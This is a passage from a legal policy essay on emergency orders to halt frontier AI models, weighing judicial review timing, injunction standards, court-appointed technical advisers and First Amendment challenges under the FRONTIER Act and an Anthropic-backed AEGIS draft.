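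In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the draft by comparing it with existing laws on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He wants a court to act quickly in an emergency. Workplace law follows this model. A safety inspector who finds an imminent danger at a factory cannot close it, so the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge, who can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer. A mine inspector, however, can order people out immediately.

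Mowshowitz replies that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, unlike the ordinary dangers of factories and chemicals. He adds that a court order issued without notice already stops the danger first and leaves the argument for later. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, provided the judge can act within hours and accept preliminary evidence.

In posts collected by Mowshowitz, Charlie Bullock calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. He worries that a president could abuse a stronger power, but still thinks bills introduced after the summer's incidents should go further than the FRONTIER Act did. Hashim is more critical. He thinks the draft arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, partly because it would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He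 sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it.

The Pentagon litigation supports Anthropic's fear that officials would abuse a halt power, because a federal judge found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. This is a reason for a judge to review a halt order early, but it doesn't show that the review must happen before the order takes effect.

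Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe over the next year, with the risk spread evenly. Waiting three days for a judge would add about $160 million in expected harm, while a groundless 45-day halt at $100 million a day would cost $4.5 billion. If judges stopped every groundless halt and no others, the wait would be worthwhile as long as at least one application in about 28 was groundless. But if the developer planned to publish the model's weights the next morning, waiting could lose the whole chance to prevent the $20 billion in expected harm.

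A court can rule on an emergency order within days, as in *Newsom v. Trump*, where California asked for one on 10 June 2025 and the trial judge ruled on 12 June. The ordinary test for such orders is a bigger obstacle than timing. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required the party seeking an order to show that irreparable harm is likely, and a 2% risk would not meet that standard. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), it said courts should apply the usual test even when a government agency requests the order, unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A law like the AEGIS draft would therefore have to state that the risk it describes is enough by itself.

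Congress could also let an order take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed that adequate evidence supported it. Under *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), a judge generally has 48 hours after a warrantless arrest to confirm that there was probable cause.

### Technical help for the judge

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Ohio v. EPA*, as first released, referred five times to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of the nitrogen oxides that form smog. The Court corrected the error, which did not affect the result. But confusing a model's raw ability with its ability when safeguards are on could easily affect a halt case.

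Judges have long disagreed about how much science they should learn. In the case about lead in gasoline, Judge David Bazelon thought that judges without scientific training should mainly make sure the agency used a fair and open procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal answered that they had to understand enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly. Under *State Farm*, judges can hardly avoid learning some of the science, because they must understand something about a technical problem to tell whether an official ignored an important part of it.

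Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a court appoint its own expert, whom both sides can question. Judges seldom appoint one; in a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so. Court-appointed experts can also take a long time to report. A judge handling lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996 and got their report about two years later.

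A technical adviser is faster. The adviser explains the subject to the judge but does not testify. A federal appeals court approved the practice in *Reilly v. United States* (1988), in which an economist helped a judge calculate damages for a child with brain injuries. But the parties may not learn what the adviser said, in which case they cannot correct a mistake. The judge could reduce this risk by asking for the advice in writing and showing it to both sides.

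Under the FRONTIER Act, neither kind of expert could investigate much further, because a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the record the agency had. An expert could explain why a test had no active defenders but usually could not rerun it. Under the AEGIS draft, a court-appointed expert could test the model again if there was time. Both proposals would send every case to the same federal court in Washington, which could choose and vet its advisers before any emergency.

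A written record of dissent would also help the judge see where the finding was weakest. Courts usually do not see the internal advice behind an official's decision, so a judge might otherwise never learn that the Under Secretary for AI Security had called the evidence inadequate. The Secretary could still win, since she may choose between reasonable experts. She would need to explain her choice, and answering the objection would strengthen her finding.

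Internal records can also reveal that the government's stated reason for a decision is false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), an earlier Commerce Secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court blocked the question 5–4 because the official reason seemed contrived. The challengers got some of those documents only because a judge had ordered the government to hand over more than its original record, which courts rarely do.

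### How a free speech claim could raise the proof required

A developer might argue that a halt order violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A judge would then examine the evidence more closely than *Baltimore Gas* requires, but how much more closely would depend on the claim.

The developer could claim that the order was retaliation for its speech. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), it would first have to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the order. The government would then have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have issued the order anyway. This would shift the argument from how dangerous the model was to what officials would have done without the speech, so their treatment of rival models with similar test results would be important evidence.

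Anthropic's two cases show how much depends on the first step. The San Francisco judge relied on the Pentagon's own complaint about the company's conduct in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that a contract dispute had prompted the Pentagon to act, noting that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety.

The other claim is that the order restricts speech itself. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Courts have generally treated computer code as speech but let governments regulate what the code does.

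If an order restricted speech only incidentally, for example by stopping a model from attacking networks, a court would probably require real evidence of harm but defer to the government's reasonable predictions, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. An order aimed at the content of a model's output would be much harder to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies and asked the Court to defer to its prediction of harm. The Court refused, saying that California had to show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

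Suppose tests suggest that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic, but the estimate is heavily disputed. A well-explained finding based on those tests would probably survive under *Baltimore Gas*, but might well fail under *Brown* because the evidence is ambiguous. A court could decide that the First Amendment doesn't protect detailed weapon instructions, or that preventing mass deaths justifies acting on less certain proof, but no Supreme Court decision settles either question for AI.

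The strictest test also requires the government to use the least restrictive effective measure. An order that blocked a model's answers about dangerous pathogens would be easier to defend than one that took the whole model offline, and the FRONTIER Act would allow the narrower order.
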